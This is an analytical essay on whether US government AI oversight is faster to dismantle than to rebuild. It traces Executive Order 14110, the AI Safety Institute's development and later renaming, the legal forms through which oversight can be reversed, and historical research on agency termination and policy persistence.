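# Dismantling and rebuilding AI oversight: unequal speeds and their consequences

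## The claim and what it would take to prove it

AI oversight is the work governments do to test, monitor or regulate AI systems and the companies that develop them. In the United States, President Joe Biden set much of federal oversight policy in October 2023 through Executive Order 14110, a set of written instructions to federal agencies. Within days, the Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute (AISI), an office to test frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of his inauguration. The institute was by then more than a year old and had about 30 employees, according to Bloomberg Law's *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO* (2025).

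A day on one side, a year and 30 people on the other. The contrast suggests that oversight is much easier to destroy than to build, and that a country whose governments alternate will therefore end up with less and less of it. Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. A new president can end a predecessor's oversight policy in a day. (For an executive order this is settled law. For other legal forms it is mostly false.)
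2. An oversight body needs years to hire specialists, work out its tests and get companies to open their models to it. (Needs evidence, especially on which of these takes the time.)
3. When the policy ends, the body loses its people, methods and access, and loses them fast. (Needs evidence.)
4. A later government that wants the body back must start from well below the old level. (Needs evidence.)
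5. Power changes hands again before the rebuilding is complete. (Needs evidence.)
6. Each round therefore leaves less oversight than the one before. (Follows only if everything above holds, round after round.)

The AISI complicates the idea that capacity disappears when the policy does. Robusto, in *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next?*, pointed out that the Commerce Department had created the institute under its older powers, so its staff could keep working until told to stop. Robusto wrote for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had campaigned for the institute, but the legal point does not depend on that. A month later Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*, wrongly judged from reports of coming layoffs that the institute was "effectively done for anyway". By mid-2026 the same office,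 which the administration had renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was still testing frontier models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* credited it with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, though with little money or influence.

### The legal forms and how each one ends

How quickly a government can end oversight depends first on the oversight's legal form. Two reports from the US Congressional Research Service cover most of the law: *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) and *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* (Bowers and Sheffner, 2021).

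| Form | Who creates it | Who can end it | Procedure for ending it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president | Any sitting president; Congress, where the order uses power that Congress delegated | A new order, effective at once; or a law |
| Agency guidance (a statement of policy or interpretation without the force of law) | The agency | The agency, often on White House instructions | Withdrawal or replacement, normally without public comment |
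| Rule (a binding regulation) | An agency, under power from Congress | The agency; Congress; a court | Public notice, comment and a reasoned final rule; a law or joint resolution; a judgment |
| Budget line | Congress | Congress, by cancelling it or by not renewing it | A law, or the passing of the expiry date |
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | A later Congress in the same way; a court | A new law; a judgment |

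An executive order does not expire when the president who issued it leaves office, but a successor can revoke it "without delay and without consulting with the other branches", in Richards's words, unless Congress has written its terms into statute. For example, George H. W. Bush issued an order on labour-union notices in federal contracts in April 1992, Clinton revoked it in February 1993, George W. Bush revoked the revocation in February 2001, and Obama revoked that in January 2009. The same customary drafting process applies to issuing and revoking an order, because a revocation is itself an executive order. Agencies often go through three rounds of comments, but presidents can skip the process in either case because no law penalises them for doing so.

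Guidance is nearly as easy to change. The Congressional Research Service (2025) gives the definition from Trump's first term, under which guidance is a statement "of general applicability and future effect" on a statutory, regulatory or technical issue. It also notes that new administrations have frozen their predecessors' guidance and unfinished rules. In January 2025 Trump gave his budget director 60 days to revise the Biden memorandum on how federal agencies may use AI.

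Rules take longer to undo, because rescinding one requires the same slow process as making one. The agency must generally publish a proposal, take comments and issue what amounts to a new rule, and Bowers and Sheffner stress that courts scrutinise the rescission as closely as they would the original. This protects only finished rules. Biden's Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 that developers report on their frontier models, but it had not issued a final rule when he left office, so a general freeze on pending rules was enough to stop the proposal.

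One procedure does make a repeal harder to reverse than the rule was to write. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, Congress can overturn a rule by joint resolution, and the agency may not then issue one that is "substantially the same" without new authority from Congress (Congressional Research Service, 2016). GAO, the audit office of Congress, counts 42 rules that Congress has overturned this way. The Act also covers some guidance, but not presidential orders, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)*. It does not single out oversight, because a hostile Congress could also overturn a rule that loosens requirements and block its return.

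Budget lines have a different bias. Most appropriations last a year, and money that an agency has not committed by the expiry date goes back to the Treasury, as the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *"Pocket Rescissions" Are Illegal* describes. A body therefore loses its funding unless Congress passes a new act each time. On the ordinary reading of the law, a president who wants to cancel money sooner must ask Congress. The Trump administration disputes that reading and holds that a president can propose a cancellation so late in the fiscal year that the money expires before Congress has answered (a "pocket rescission"). GAO holds that the president must release the money in time for agencies to use it. The Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* gives the arguments on both sides.

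A statute is the most durable of the five, so supporters of federal testing have asked for one. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported that H.R. 9363, a bipartisan bill to write CAISI into law with $20 million a year in funding, passed the House science committee unanimously in mid-2026. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, said at a House hearing the following month that CAISI needed closer to $100 million a year.

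### An order is not a body

All five forms are instruments. What an oversight body can do depends on its capacity, meaning its legal authority, money, skilled staff, test methods and access to models. An instrument gives the body authority and sometimes money, but someone then has to build the rest.

This matters for the opening contrast, because revoking an order and staffing an institute are different kinds of act. The difference in speed disappears when one order is compared with another. Transformer's *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable* recounts that Trump signed an AI oversight order of his own sixteen months into his term. It sets up voluntary government testing of advanced models for up to 30 days before wider release. The White House had haggled over the draft for weeks, but signing it took no longer than the revocation had.

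The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency is one of the agencies that must set up the testing, but the same administration had already cut its staff by a third, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The order does not specify how the agency will get the staff it needs. Obama faced a similar problem with his order on the Guantánamo Bay detention facility, which was supposed to be the first step toward closing it. The Congressional Research Service uses that order to show that an order alone does not always achieve its goal, even where the president has wide latitude.

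So any difference in speed between dismantling and rebuilding must lie mainly in people, methods and access. Staff are probably the slowest to rebuild. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told Congress that testing specialists can easily earn more in private companies, and that the government needs to attract them for "tours of duty". Methods may survive the loss of the office that developed them. The UK's counterpart institute has published Inspect, its software for evaluating models, which would stay available even if the institute closed. There is no reason to expect every part of capacity to decay at the same rate.

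*Structural Deregulation*, an article in the *Harvard Law Review*, draws nearly the same line for agencies in general. It separates "substantive" deregulation, the repeal of particular rules and policies, from "structural" deregulation, which wears down an agency's staff, leadership, money, expertise and reputation. Substantive deregulation usually has to follow public procedures, and a later president can reverse it fairly easily, while structural deregulation happens largely out of view and can do lasting harm. Part of the reason is that the federal law requiring notice and comment for rules exempts matters of "agency management or personnel". A president must therefore explain the repeal of a rule to the public, but mostly doesn't have to explain leaving the posts of the people who enforce it empty.

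Even a statute is weak protection for an agency's capacity. Congress created the US Department of Education by law and has not repealed that law, but the administration cut nearly half of the department's workforce in March 2025, as Axios' *Supreme Court gives Trump green light to fire Education Department workers* (2025) reports. In July the Supreme Court, over three dissents, let the layoffs of roughly 1,400 employees go ahead while the case continued. Walsh (2025), in *Trump Admin. Can Proceed With Ed. Dept. Layoffs, Supreme Court Rules*, notes that this was not a final ruling on the merits. Still, a win for the challengers years later would not by itself bring back staff who had found other work. In March 2025 Trump also ordered the Institute of Museum and Library Services, a small federal grant agency, to shrink to the minimum that the law required, and it stopped performing its functions.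 GAO later concluded that withholding the agency's money had broken the law.

Britain has the reverse combination. Its AI Security Institute has no legislative basis, and the government renamed it and narrowed its mandate within 15 months of its founding, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) records. Yet by Transformer's count it has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. A weak body can have a strong legal instrument behind it, and a capable one can have almost none, so counting revoked orders or enacted laws doesn't measure the capacity for oversight.

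### Faster, cheaper, cumulative

People who say that oversight is easier to destroy than to build may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The claim of unequal speeds may mean that dismantling an AI oversight body takes less time than building it, a condition called speed asymmetry. Testing this requires fixing a level of capacity, then comparing how long a body took to reach that level with how long it took to fall back from it. A body would count against the claim if it lost its founding order and political support but kept most of its specialists and its access to models for as long as it had taken to acquire them. So would a body that a government rebuilt from almost nothing within months. The AISI's survival is only partial evidence against the claim, because Trump never ordered it to close.

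The claim could also be that dismantling oversight takes less money, legal risk or political effort than building it. This is separate from speed. An agency may take two years to rescind a rule but meet little difficulty, while a president who suddenly closes an oversight body may face a court fight and an angry industry. Resistance is therefore the evidence to look for. Before the revocation, more than 45 groups, including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Palantir, had urged Congress to give the AISI a permanent legal basis. The claim would fail if supporters like these regularly forced governments to retreat, or made closing a body take more money, legal risk or political effort than founding it had.

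Michigan's MiDAS system shows that installing an algorithm can also be hard to reverse. In 2013 a state agency introduced software that led to fraud accusations against roughly forty thousand benefit recipients. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) traces how a single administrative decision, carried out over several months, took nine years to reverse through a legal settlement, amendments to state law and a state supreme court judgment. A $20 million compensation settlement followed in 2024. The paper proposes that reversal costs ten times as much as the first step, but one case is not enough to establish that ratio. The case does suggest that whoever can act by administrative decision has an advantage over opponents who need courts and legislatures. That is sometimes the person dismantling oversight, but in Michigan it was the agency installing the algorithm.

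Finally, they may mean that the losses accumulate. A one-way ratchet is a series of swings (reversals of policy, usually after a change of government) in which each full round of cutting and rebuilding leaves less oversight than the one before. If C₁, C₂ and C₃ are a body's capacity at the end of successive rounds, the claim is that C₁ > C₂ > C₃, and so on. This does not follow from cutting being faster than rebuilding. A body that takes four years to build and one year to lose will regain its old level every time, provided that each rebuilding government stays for four years and makes the effort. A body that comes out of a full round at or above its earlier level is evidence against a ratchet.

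The events of 2026 are only limited evidence against the claim. By May, the government that had revoked Biden's order was considering oversight of advanced models, while CAISI announced testing partnerships with Google, Microsoft and xAI (Fortune, 2026). But CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two years before, and that budget has surely shrunk relative to the number and power of the models that need testing. In November, after the office had been renamed again, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Federal testing of frontier models began only in 2023, and one cutback followed by a partial recovery cannot establish a pattern. Evidence for or against accumulation has to come largely from older public bodies, which have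 been through more changes of government.

### What if the values stick instead?

A second possibility is that repeated swings leave the amount of oversight roughly where it was but entrench its purpose, making that purpose hard for later governments to change. A count of staff and dollars would miss this. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, describe how incumbents insulate themselves and their favoured policies from normal democratic change. Some methods are formal, such as rules that make a law or a constitution hard to amend. Others are functional, such as adopting a policy that strengthens the government's allies or weakens its opponents. Such a policy then has defenders, even though any majority could lawfully repeal it.

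The two possibilities overlap only when a government damages an agency so badly that the next government spends its whole term repairing it. The first government has then entrenched the absence of oversight, and *Structural Deregulation* objects to the practice partly for that reason. In other cases, a ratchet should gradually eliminate all of an oversight body's work, whereas entrenchment should preserve some of its purposes and make them steadily harder to change.

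Federal guidance on the government's own use of AI gives a small example of such sorting. In December 2020, at the end of Trump's first term, the government began requiring agencies to keep inventories of their AI systems. A 2024 memorandum under Biden added duties to notify people, let them opt out, and give them human review and appeal. The memorandum that replaced it in April 2025 kept the inventories, appeal and human oversight but dropped notice and opt-out. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) trace this sequence in *Between Niti and Nyaya* and observe that the inventory requirement lasted, while the duty to notify people was added and then removed.

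More oversight existed here in 2025 than in 2020. But while the rules that let officials see their own systems have now survived two changes of government, the duty to notify citizens that a machine was involved did not survive one. This might be the start of entrenchment, or it might be one administration's preference, which the next could reverse with another memorandum. To tell which, we would need to see a government that wanted to restore the notice duty and found that it could not easily do so.

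## How public bodies and rules were undone before AI

Long before AI, scholars of American government worried about a ratchet in the opposite direction. They thought that federal agencies and rules piled up and almost never went away. Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, supplied the best-known numbers. Of the 175 organisations he listed in the federal executive departments of 1923, only 27 (about 15%) had disappeared by 1973, and there were 246 new ones.

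The usual explanation for why agencies last was that they gain political supporters. An agency serves some group, such as farmers or veterans, the group defends it in Congress, and the tie grows stronger with age. The political scientist Theodore Lowi concluded that the longer agencies survive, the more likely they are to continue. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) traces this reasoning to Herbert Simon and his colleagues in 1950.

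In *Going by the Book*, Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan (1982) described a similar process for rules, which they called the regulatory ratchet. An accident or scandal leads to demands for a new rule. Nothing creates comparable pressure to remove an old one, because removal saves many firms a little each, while the official who removes it takes the blame if another accident follows.

Robert Higgs (1987) argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* that government expands in emergencies such as wars and depressions and shrinks afterwards, but not back to the size it would have been without the emergency. Part of what remains is precedent. President Wilson closed the War Industries Board, which had directed American manufacturing in the First World War, within two months of the armistice. When Franklin Roosevelt wanted to organise industry again in 1933, he used the board as a model for the National Recovery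 Administration and chose a man who had worked with the board to run it.

These arguments predict that AI oversight will tend to grow. Serious AI incidents should lead to new rules, each new body should gain defenders through policy feedback, and few officials should want to risk removing a safeguard just before it is needed. If Higgs is right, even a body that is closed completely leaves something for the next government to build on.

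### Counting the agencies that closed

Kaufman's method made agencies look more durable than they were. He compared the agencies that existed at two dates, so he missed any that opened and closed in between, such as one that lasted from 1933 to 1943. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010) point out in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* that Kaufman admitted his selection leaned heavily toward continuity. Reason's review of his book, *Are Government Organization Immortal?; Bureaucracy*, nevertheless reported that he had answered yes to his own question.

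Boin and colleagues examined a group that included many agencies of the kind he had missed. They found 63 federal organisations that began during Roosevelt's first term, between 1933 and 1936. Just over half lasted 12 years or less, and only 16 still existed in 2007.

The larger study, Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), followed 426 federal agencies founded between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them no longer existed. (Lewis gives this as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.) Lewis then estimated what changed an agency's hazard rate, its chance of ending in a given year if it had survived until then.

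An agency's hazard of termination was about 67% higher when the president was from the opposite party to the president at its creation. It was also about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress as when control was divided. The hazard rose most, by 236%, when an agency founded under one party's unified government later faced a unified government of the other party. Agencies that Congress created by law were about half as likely to end as those the executive created alone. In Britain, too, ministers between 1989 and 2012 tended to close executive agencies that earlier ministers had set up, and an agency's record against its performance targets made no difference to its risk of closure.

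The first half of the ratchet claim has support. Agencies do end, and they end more often when their opponents take power. There is also some evidence that they end more often under Republican presidents. In Lewis's model, the hazard of termination was about 46% higher than under Democratic presidents, after controlling for who had created the agencies. In the later model by Carpenter and Lewis, which left out temporary agencies, it was about 95% higher.

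But the number of agencies kept rising throughout the period, because governments created new ones faster than they closed old ones. In some periods, opponents did not cause most of the closures. Democratic presidents and Congresses abolished 83% of the New Deal organisations that were closed, often during the 1930s and 1940s, before any Republican government could have done so. Reagan, who had promised to cut the bureaucracy, did not abolish any.

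An agency's staff and work can continue after it closes. Lewis counts an agency as terminated if it lost its name, place and functions, even when many of its staff carried on elsewhere. The Interstate Commerce Commission closed in 1995, and a new board in the Department of Transportation took over its remaining work. The same year, the new Republican Congress ended two science agencies in the Interior Department. Most of the people and functions of the National Biological Service moved to the US Geological Survey. By contrast, Congress dismantled the Bureau of Mines, which had existed since the early twentieth century, within three months, eliminating more than 1,200 jobs. A count of closures would treat the two science agencies alike, but only the Bureau of Mines is a good example of speed asymmetry.

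An agency's age also affects its risk of being closed, though not in the way Lowi expected. Carpenter and Lewis reanalysed 398 of the agencies and found that the risk is low at first, peaks at around five years, and then mostly declines. (In their conclusion they put the peak at 12 years, and their models are consistent with anything from two to 12.) They attribute this pattern to learning. Politicians know little about a new agency, and news about it is rare and usually bad, so they wait for a few failures before deciding to close it. On this evidence, an AI oversight body founded in 2023 would now be in or near the period when closure is most likely.

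The same paper found that agency closures fell as the deficit rose, the opposite of what would be expected if governments closed agencies to save money. Carpenter and Lewis attribute this to the costs of closure, which include severance, relocation, winning over the agency's supporters, and reassigning duties that the law still requires. In 1996 the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, made the same argument to Congress in defense of her department. She had an obvious interest in doing so, but the deficit finding is consistent with her argument.

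Carpenter and Lewis also assume in their model that termination is irreversible, on the ground that it is "virtually impossible to recreate the same agency after terminating it". They did not measure this, so it is not strong support for a ratchet. Their data record when agencies ended, but not how long it took to replace them. The survival studies show that dismantling is common but provide almost no evidence about rebuilding.

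### Orders and votes

Executive orders have a similar political history. In *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, Sharece Thrower (2017) traced orders from the 1930s onward and found that later presidents often amend or revoke them, particularly when their ideology is far from the issuing president's. Orders are easy to revoke, but not every successor does so, because most orders deal with matters that the next president has no reason to reopen. Orders on AI have been unlikely to be left alone for that reason.

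Laws, by contrast, can last for decades even when they barely pass. In a Stanford job market paper publicized by Cowen (2023) in *Persistence in policy*, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff examined more than 800 state policies that had gone to close referendums since 1900, comparing those that barely passed with those that barely failed. The two groups should have been about equally popular, so later differences between them are probably due to the vote itself. Passing raised a policy's chance of being in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. He found similar persistence in congressional legislation and in referendums abroad.

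That helps anyone who gets an oversight statute passed, but defeats tend to last too. The gap could not be so large if most of the narrowly defeated proposals had passed a few years later. A legislature that narrowly rejects AI oversight, or narrowly votes to prohibit it, may therefore settle the matter for just as long. Freitas-Groff also found somewhat less persistence for proposals that affected more people or received more news coverage before the vote, so AI laws may be less durable than his average. A policy can also stay "operative" in his sense while the office that carries it out has hardly any staff.

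### What courts require of a reversal

The rules that agencies write fall between orders and statutes. Courts require an agency to justify a repeal as carefully as a new rule, largely because of a dispute over car safety. In 1977 the US Department of Transportation required carmakers to install airbags or automatic seat belts. In 1981, under Reagan, the department's road safety agency rescinded the requirement before it took effect. Insurers sued, and in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) the Supreme Court held that the rescission was unlawful because the agency had not given adequate reasons. In particular, it had not considered the obvious alternative of requiring airbags alone.

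The Court counted about 60 rulemaking notices on the requirement, which successive officials had by then imposed, amended, rescinded, reimposed and rescinded again. The department issued a new version in 1984, and in 1991 Congress wrote an airbag requirement into statute, leaving more regulation than when the policy swings began two decades earlier.

In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court decided what a federal agency must show when it changes a policy. The Federal Communications Commission had begun to treat even isolated swear words on television as indecent, after years of tolerating them. A five-justice majority held that courts should not review a change of policy more strictly than a new policy. The agency must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it, but need not show that the new policy is better than the old. It must give a more detailed explanation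 if it contradicts its own earlier findings of fact, or if people have relied on the old policy. A rule based on published test results would therefore be harder to withdraw than one based on a general worry about AI.

Under both cases, a government that wants to restore a rule must meet the same requirements as the one that removed it, so neither favours deregulation. These requirements protect only finished rules, which is a difficulty for oversight because finishing a rule can take most of a presidential term.

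The Congressional Review Act is the exception because it bars agencies from reissuing a rule that Congress has overturned. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration spent about a decade on a rule to reduce workplace injuries from lifting and repetitive movement, and issued it in November 2000. Congress overturned the rule in March 2001, and the agency has never issued a replacement.

This is about as close to the ratchet as the older record comes. The rule took ten years of work, was undone in four months, and has not been restored in the quarter-century since. The case is also unusual, because the Act's fast procedure reaches only recent rules, roughly those from the last months of a departing administration, and agencies can avoid it by finishing rules earlier. Even the bar on issuing a similar rule is not absolute. In 2017 Congress overturned a Securities and Exchange Commission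 rule that made oil and mining companies disclose payments to governments. The underlying statute still required the commission to write such a rule, so it adopted a different version in 2020.

### Trump v. Slaughter

Until recently Congress could also slow a new president down by putting an agency under a commission whose members served fixed terms and could be removed by the president only for cause, such as neglect of duty. According to Boin and colleagues, Lewis's later work found that agencies outside existing departments, with fixed terms and party limits on appointments, were significantly less likely to be terminated. The legal basis for the limit on removal was *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, a 1935 Supreme Court decision about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

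The Court overruled it on 29 June 2026. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, which an FTC commissioner brought over her dismissal, six justices held that the president may remove FTC commissioners at will. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so anyone who exercises it must answer to the president. The majority counted writing binding rules, deciding cases inside the agency and suing in federal court as executive power. Justice Sotomayor's dissent, which two others joined, objected that the Constitution contains no provision on removal and that the ruling upsets more than a century of practice.

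The decision formally covers only the FTC, but dozens of other commissions have similar protections, and those protections now look weak. Trump had already dismissed Democratic members of other agencies, including those that deal with discrimination at work and unsafe products (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). The Federal Reserve is the main exception, because the Court kept the protection for its governors in a separate ruling the same day. According to Bomboy's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (2026), that ruling was narrow and rested on the administration's failure to let a governor answer the charges before dismissing her.

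*Slaughter* does not abolish any agency or repeal any rule. A commission full of the president's allies must still follow *State Farm* when it withdraws a regulation. The ruling speeds up changes of leadership in both directions, because the next president can dismiss those allies just as quickly.

Removing a commission member is still faster than replacing one, because a dismissal takes effect at once and a replacement needs Senate confirmation. Some commissions cannot act without a quorum, a minimum number of members. After Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, the board lacked a quorum for most of the year. The Congressional Research Service lists quorum requirements among the ways Congress could still restrain a president's control of an agency. These requirements give the Senate leverage over appointments, but they also let a president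 stop an agency from acting by dismissing members.

The ruling also complicates the design of any future AI regulator, because the more authority Congress gives such a body over developers, the less it can shield the body's leaders from dismissal. The majority wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties". A commission that could order companies to submit their models for testing would almost certainly fit that description. An advisory body that tested models by agreement might not, though the Court declined to draw the boundary.

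### Agencies that close without closing

All these legal protections cover an agency's rules and formal existence, but not structural deregulation, Jody Freeman and Sharon Jacobs's term (2021) for wearing an agency down while leaving its legal mandate in place. The statistics omit it too. Carpenter and Lewis mention agencies that budget cuts have left "effectively dead", but exclude them from their analysis, partly because they consider such cases rare.

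The courts are less help here than with rules. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law in a particular case. An agency can therefore keep an inspection rule but carry out fewer inspections.

In 2019 the first Trump administration moved most posts at two Department of Agriculture research agencies, the Economic Research Service and the National Institute of Food and Agriculture, from Washington to Kansas City. Most of the affected staff left instead of moving, and output fell. In 2022 GAO found that the agencies had largely recovered their staff numbers and productivity within about two years, but that most of the workforce was new and had less experience.

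This is better evidence on rebuilding than any of the survival studies, and it is mixed. The move did damage in months that took years to repair. But the repair began under the same administration that caused the damage, and headcount recovered well within one presidential term, although the lost experience did not. How much that loss matters depends on the work. It probably matters a lot for an office that tests frontier models, because much of the skill lies in knowing what to look for and the staff have well-paid alternatives.

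### A closed office and a switched policy

Two older cases show the effect of a legal act separately from the effect of lost capacity. The first is the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress founded by statute in 1972 to get advice on science and technology independent of the executive branch and industry. It had fewer than 200 staff, cost about $20 million a year, and published about 750 reports. The Republican majority that took over Congress in 1995 stopped funding it, and it closed by the end of September. The official reason was to save money. According to Carpenter and Lewis, many Republicans also resented its expansion into subjects such as health care, which the Democratic majority had overlooked.

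Congress never repealed the statute that created the Office of Technology Assessment, so the office has existed in law for more than thirty years without an employee. Congress could revive it by funding it in an annual budget, without a court case, new authority or rulemaking, and supporters have repeatedly asked for that funding. In 2019 a House spending bill included $6 million to restart the office, but the money was dropped in negotiations with the Senate. GAO has taken on some of the office's work. Congress had GAO try out technology assessments in 2002, and GAO set up a dedicated science and technology team in 2019, 24 years after the original office closed.

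The case supports the claim that dismantling is much faster than building, since one budget cycle ended what 23 years had built. It is weaker evidence that rebuilding is inherently slow. Democrats controlled both chambers of Congress from 2007 to 2011 and did not restore the office, so part of the delay was due to a lack of interest. The office served only Congress, which funded it, and few people elsewhere missed it enough to fight for it. Its reports survived in public archives, but the staff who could have written more had dispersed.

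New presidents have restored the Mexico City policy as quickly as they have rescinded it. Reagan announced the policy in 1984 at a United Nations population conference in Mexico City. It bars foreign organisations from receiving US family planning money if they perform or promote abortion, even with funds from other sources. Clinton rescinded it in 1993, George W. Bush restored it in 2001, Obama rescinded it in 2009, Trump restored it in 2017, Biden rescinded it in 2021 and Trump restored it in 2025. All six changes came within eight days of an inauguration.

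The policy can be imposed as quickly as it can be rescinded, because it is a condition in grant agreements and needs almost no capacity of its own. For most of the policy's history, the US Agency for International Development (USAID) already had the grants, the contracting officers and the relationships with clinics, and a presidential memorandum specified which clause to include. Even the policy's consequences seem to have reversed. Nina Brooks, Eran Bendavid and Grant Miller (2019), in *USA aid policy and induced abortion in sub-Saharan Africa*, compared countries that depended heavily on US family planning aid with those that depended on it less. In the more dependent countries, contraceptive use fell and abortions rose while Bush's version was in force, and both changes reversed after Obama rescinded it.

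In 2017 Trump extended the condition from family planning money to most US global health assistance, a much larger sum. Biden still removed the wider version with one memorandum, as easily as Clinton had removed the narrower one.

In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled most of USAID's programmes and dismissed most of its staff. In July the agency stopped running foreign assistance, and the State Department took over what remained. A future president can still rescind the Mexico City policy in the first week, but the clinics will then need a functioning grants office to apply to, and the president will have to find people to run it.

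## Building US federal oversight, October 2023 to January 2025

The Biden administration took just under fifteen months to build the AI oversight that Trump inherited in January 2025. It began with Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Congress had given no agency broad authority over AI, and still had not by June 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order therefore had to rely on powers agencies already held.

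### What the order required

The strictest part of the order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. The text, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14110* (2023), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. The companies had to report:

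- the training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it from attack;
- who held the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model), and how they guarded them;
- how the model had performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to make a system do harmful things.

The order did not require a company to pass any test, or to get permission before releasing a model.

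The order used computing power as a stand-in for danger, because nobody can measure how dangerous a model is before it exists. Until Commerce set its own limits, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second, which at full speed would reach the 10²⁶ limit in under 12 days. By outside estimates, no model had reached 10²⁶ when Biden signed the order, so at first the duty mostly concerned companies' plans.

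The order also gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory, 270 days to write guidelines for developing and red-teaming these models. The Department of Energy had the same deadline for planning tools to test whether models could contribute to nuclear, biological and other threats.

Much of the rest of the order concerned civil rights, workers and consumers. It directed agencies to prevent AI from deepening discrimination in areas such as hiring, housing and healthcare, to protect workers from undue surveillance, and to enforce existing consumer law. The resulting measures varied widely in legal force. The White House's *AI Accomplishments in the Year Since the Biden-Harris Administration's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) lists both a final rule requiring transparency about predictive algorithms in certified health software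 and a set of Department of Labor principles on AI at work, which did not bind employers. Independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission fell outside the order's definition of an agency, so Biden encouraged them to act but did not instruct them to.

### Counting the finished tasks

The number of tasks in the order depends on how the text is divided. The Congressional Research Service's *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* counted more than 100 actions for over 50 federal entities. Researchers at Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) and their colleagues counted 150 requirements. On the order's first anniversary, the White House announced that agencies had completed, on schedule, all of the more than 100 actions due that year.

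The Stanford group tried to check such claims against public evidence. Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* confirmed only 11 of the 21 requirements that the White House said agencies had met by day 90, and 49 of 69 by day 180. Agencies may have met the remaining 20 without publishing anything about them. The group last updated its findings in June 2024, so they do not cover the anniversary claim.

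The White House and Stanford HAI counted the reporting duty differently. In January 2024 the White House marked it as implemented because Commerce had begun using the Defense Production Act to question developers. Stanford HAI marked it as in progress because Commerce had not named the companies that had to answer and the information had to be collected continuously. By October, according to the White House, companies had reported their test results, training plans and large computing clusters.

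Even a confirmed task could be small. The order told Commerce to *propose* rules making cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models, so Commerce met that requirement by publishing a non-binding draft. Agencies also met their deadlines partly by giving existing staff more work. "We didn't take things off their plate", said Ben Buchanan, a White House science official, according to Axios' *AI executive order hits 6-month mark* (2024). The government hired more than 250 AI specialists in the first year, but they were spread across many agencies and most had no role in testing frontier models. The count of finished tasks is good evidence that a determined White House can get agencies to produce documents quickly, but it is much weaker evidence about capacity. The AISI is a better case for judging capacity.

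### The AISI's first 446 days

| Date | Step | Days since previous step | Days since announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | Commerce announces the AISI | – | 0 |
| 7 February 2024 | Commerce names a director | 98 | 98 |
| 9 March 2024 | The AISI's first dedicated money becomes law | 31 | 129 |
| 16 April 2024 | Commerce names a head of AI safety and other senior staff | 38 | 167 |
| 26 July 2024 | The AISI publishes its first draft guidance | 101 | 268 |
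| 29 August 2024 | Anthropic and OpenAI agree to give access to models | 34 | 302 |
| 19 November 2024 | First published test of a model | 82 | 384 |
| 18 December 2024 | Second published test | 29 | 413 |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Order 14110 | 33 | 446 |

The Department of Commerce (2023) announced the institute while Vice President Kamala Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo were in Britain for an international summit on AI safety. The next day NIST invited outside organisations to join a supporting consortium, which eventually had about 280 members. The institute had no director for its first three months.

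Raimondo then chose Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic aide who had helped design the order, and made Elham Tabassi chief technology officer. Paul Christiano joined in April as head of AI safety. He had helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training models on people's judgements of their answers.

The August agreements gave the AISI access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* called them the first of their kind. They were memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), so either company could have stopped cooperating without breaking a law.

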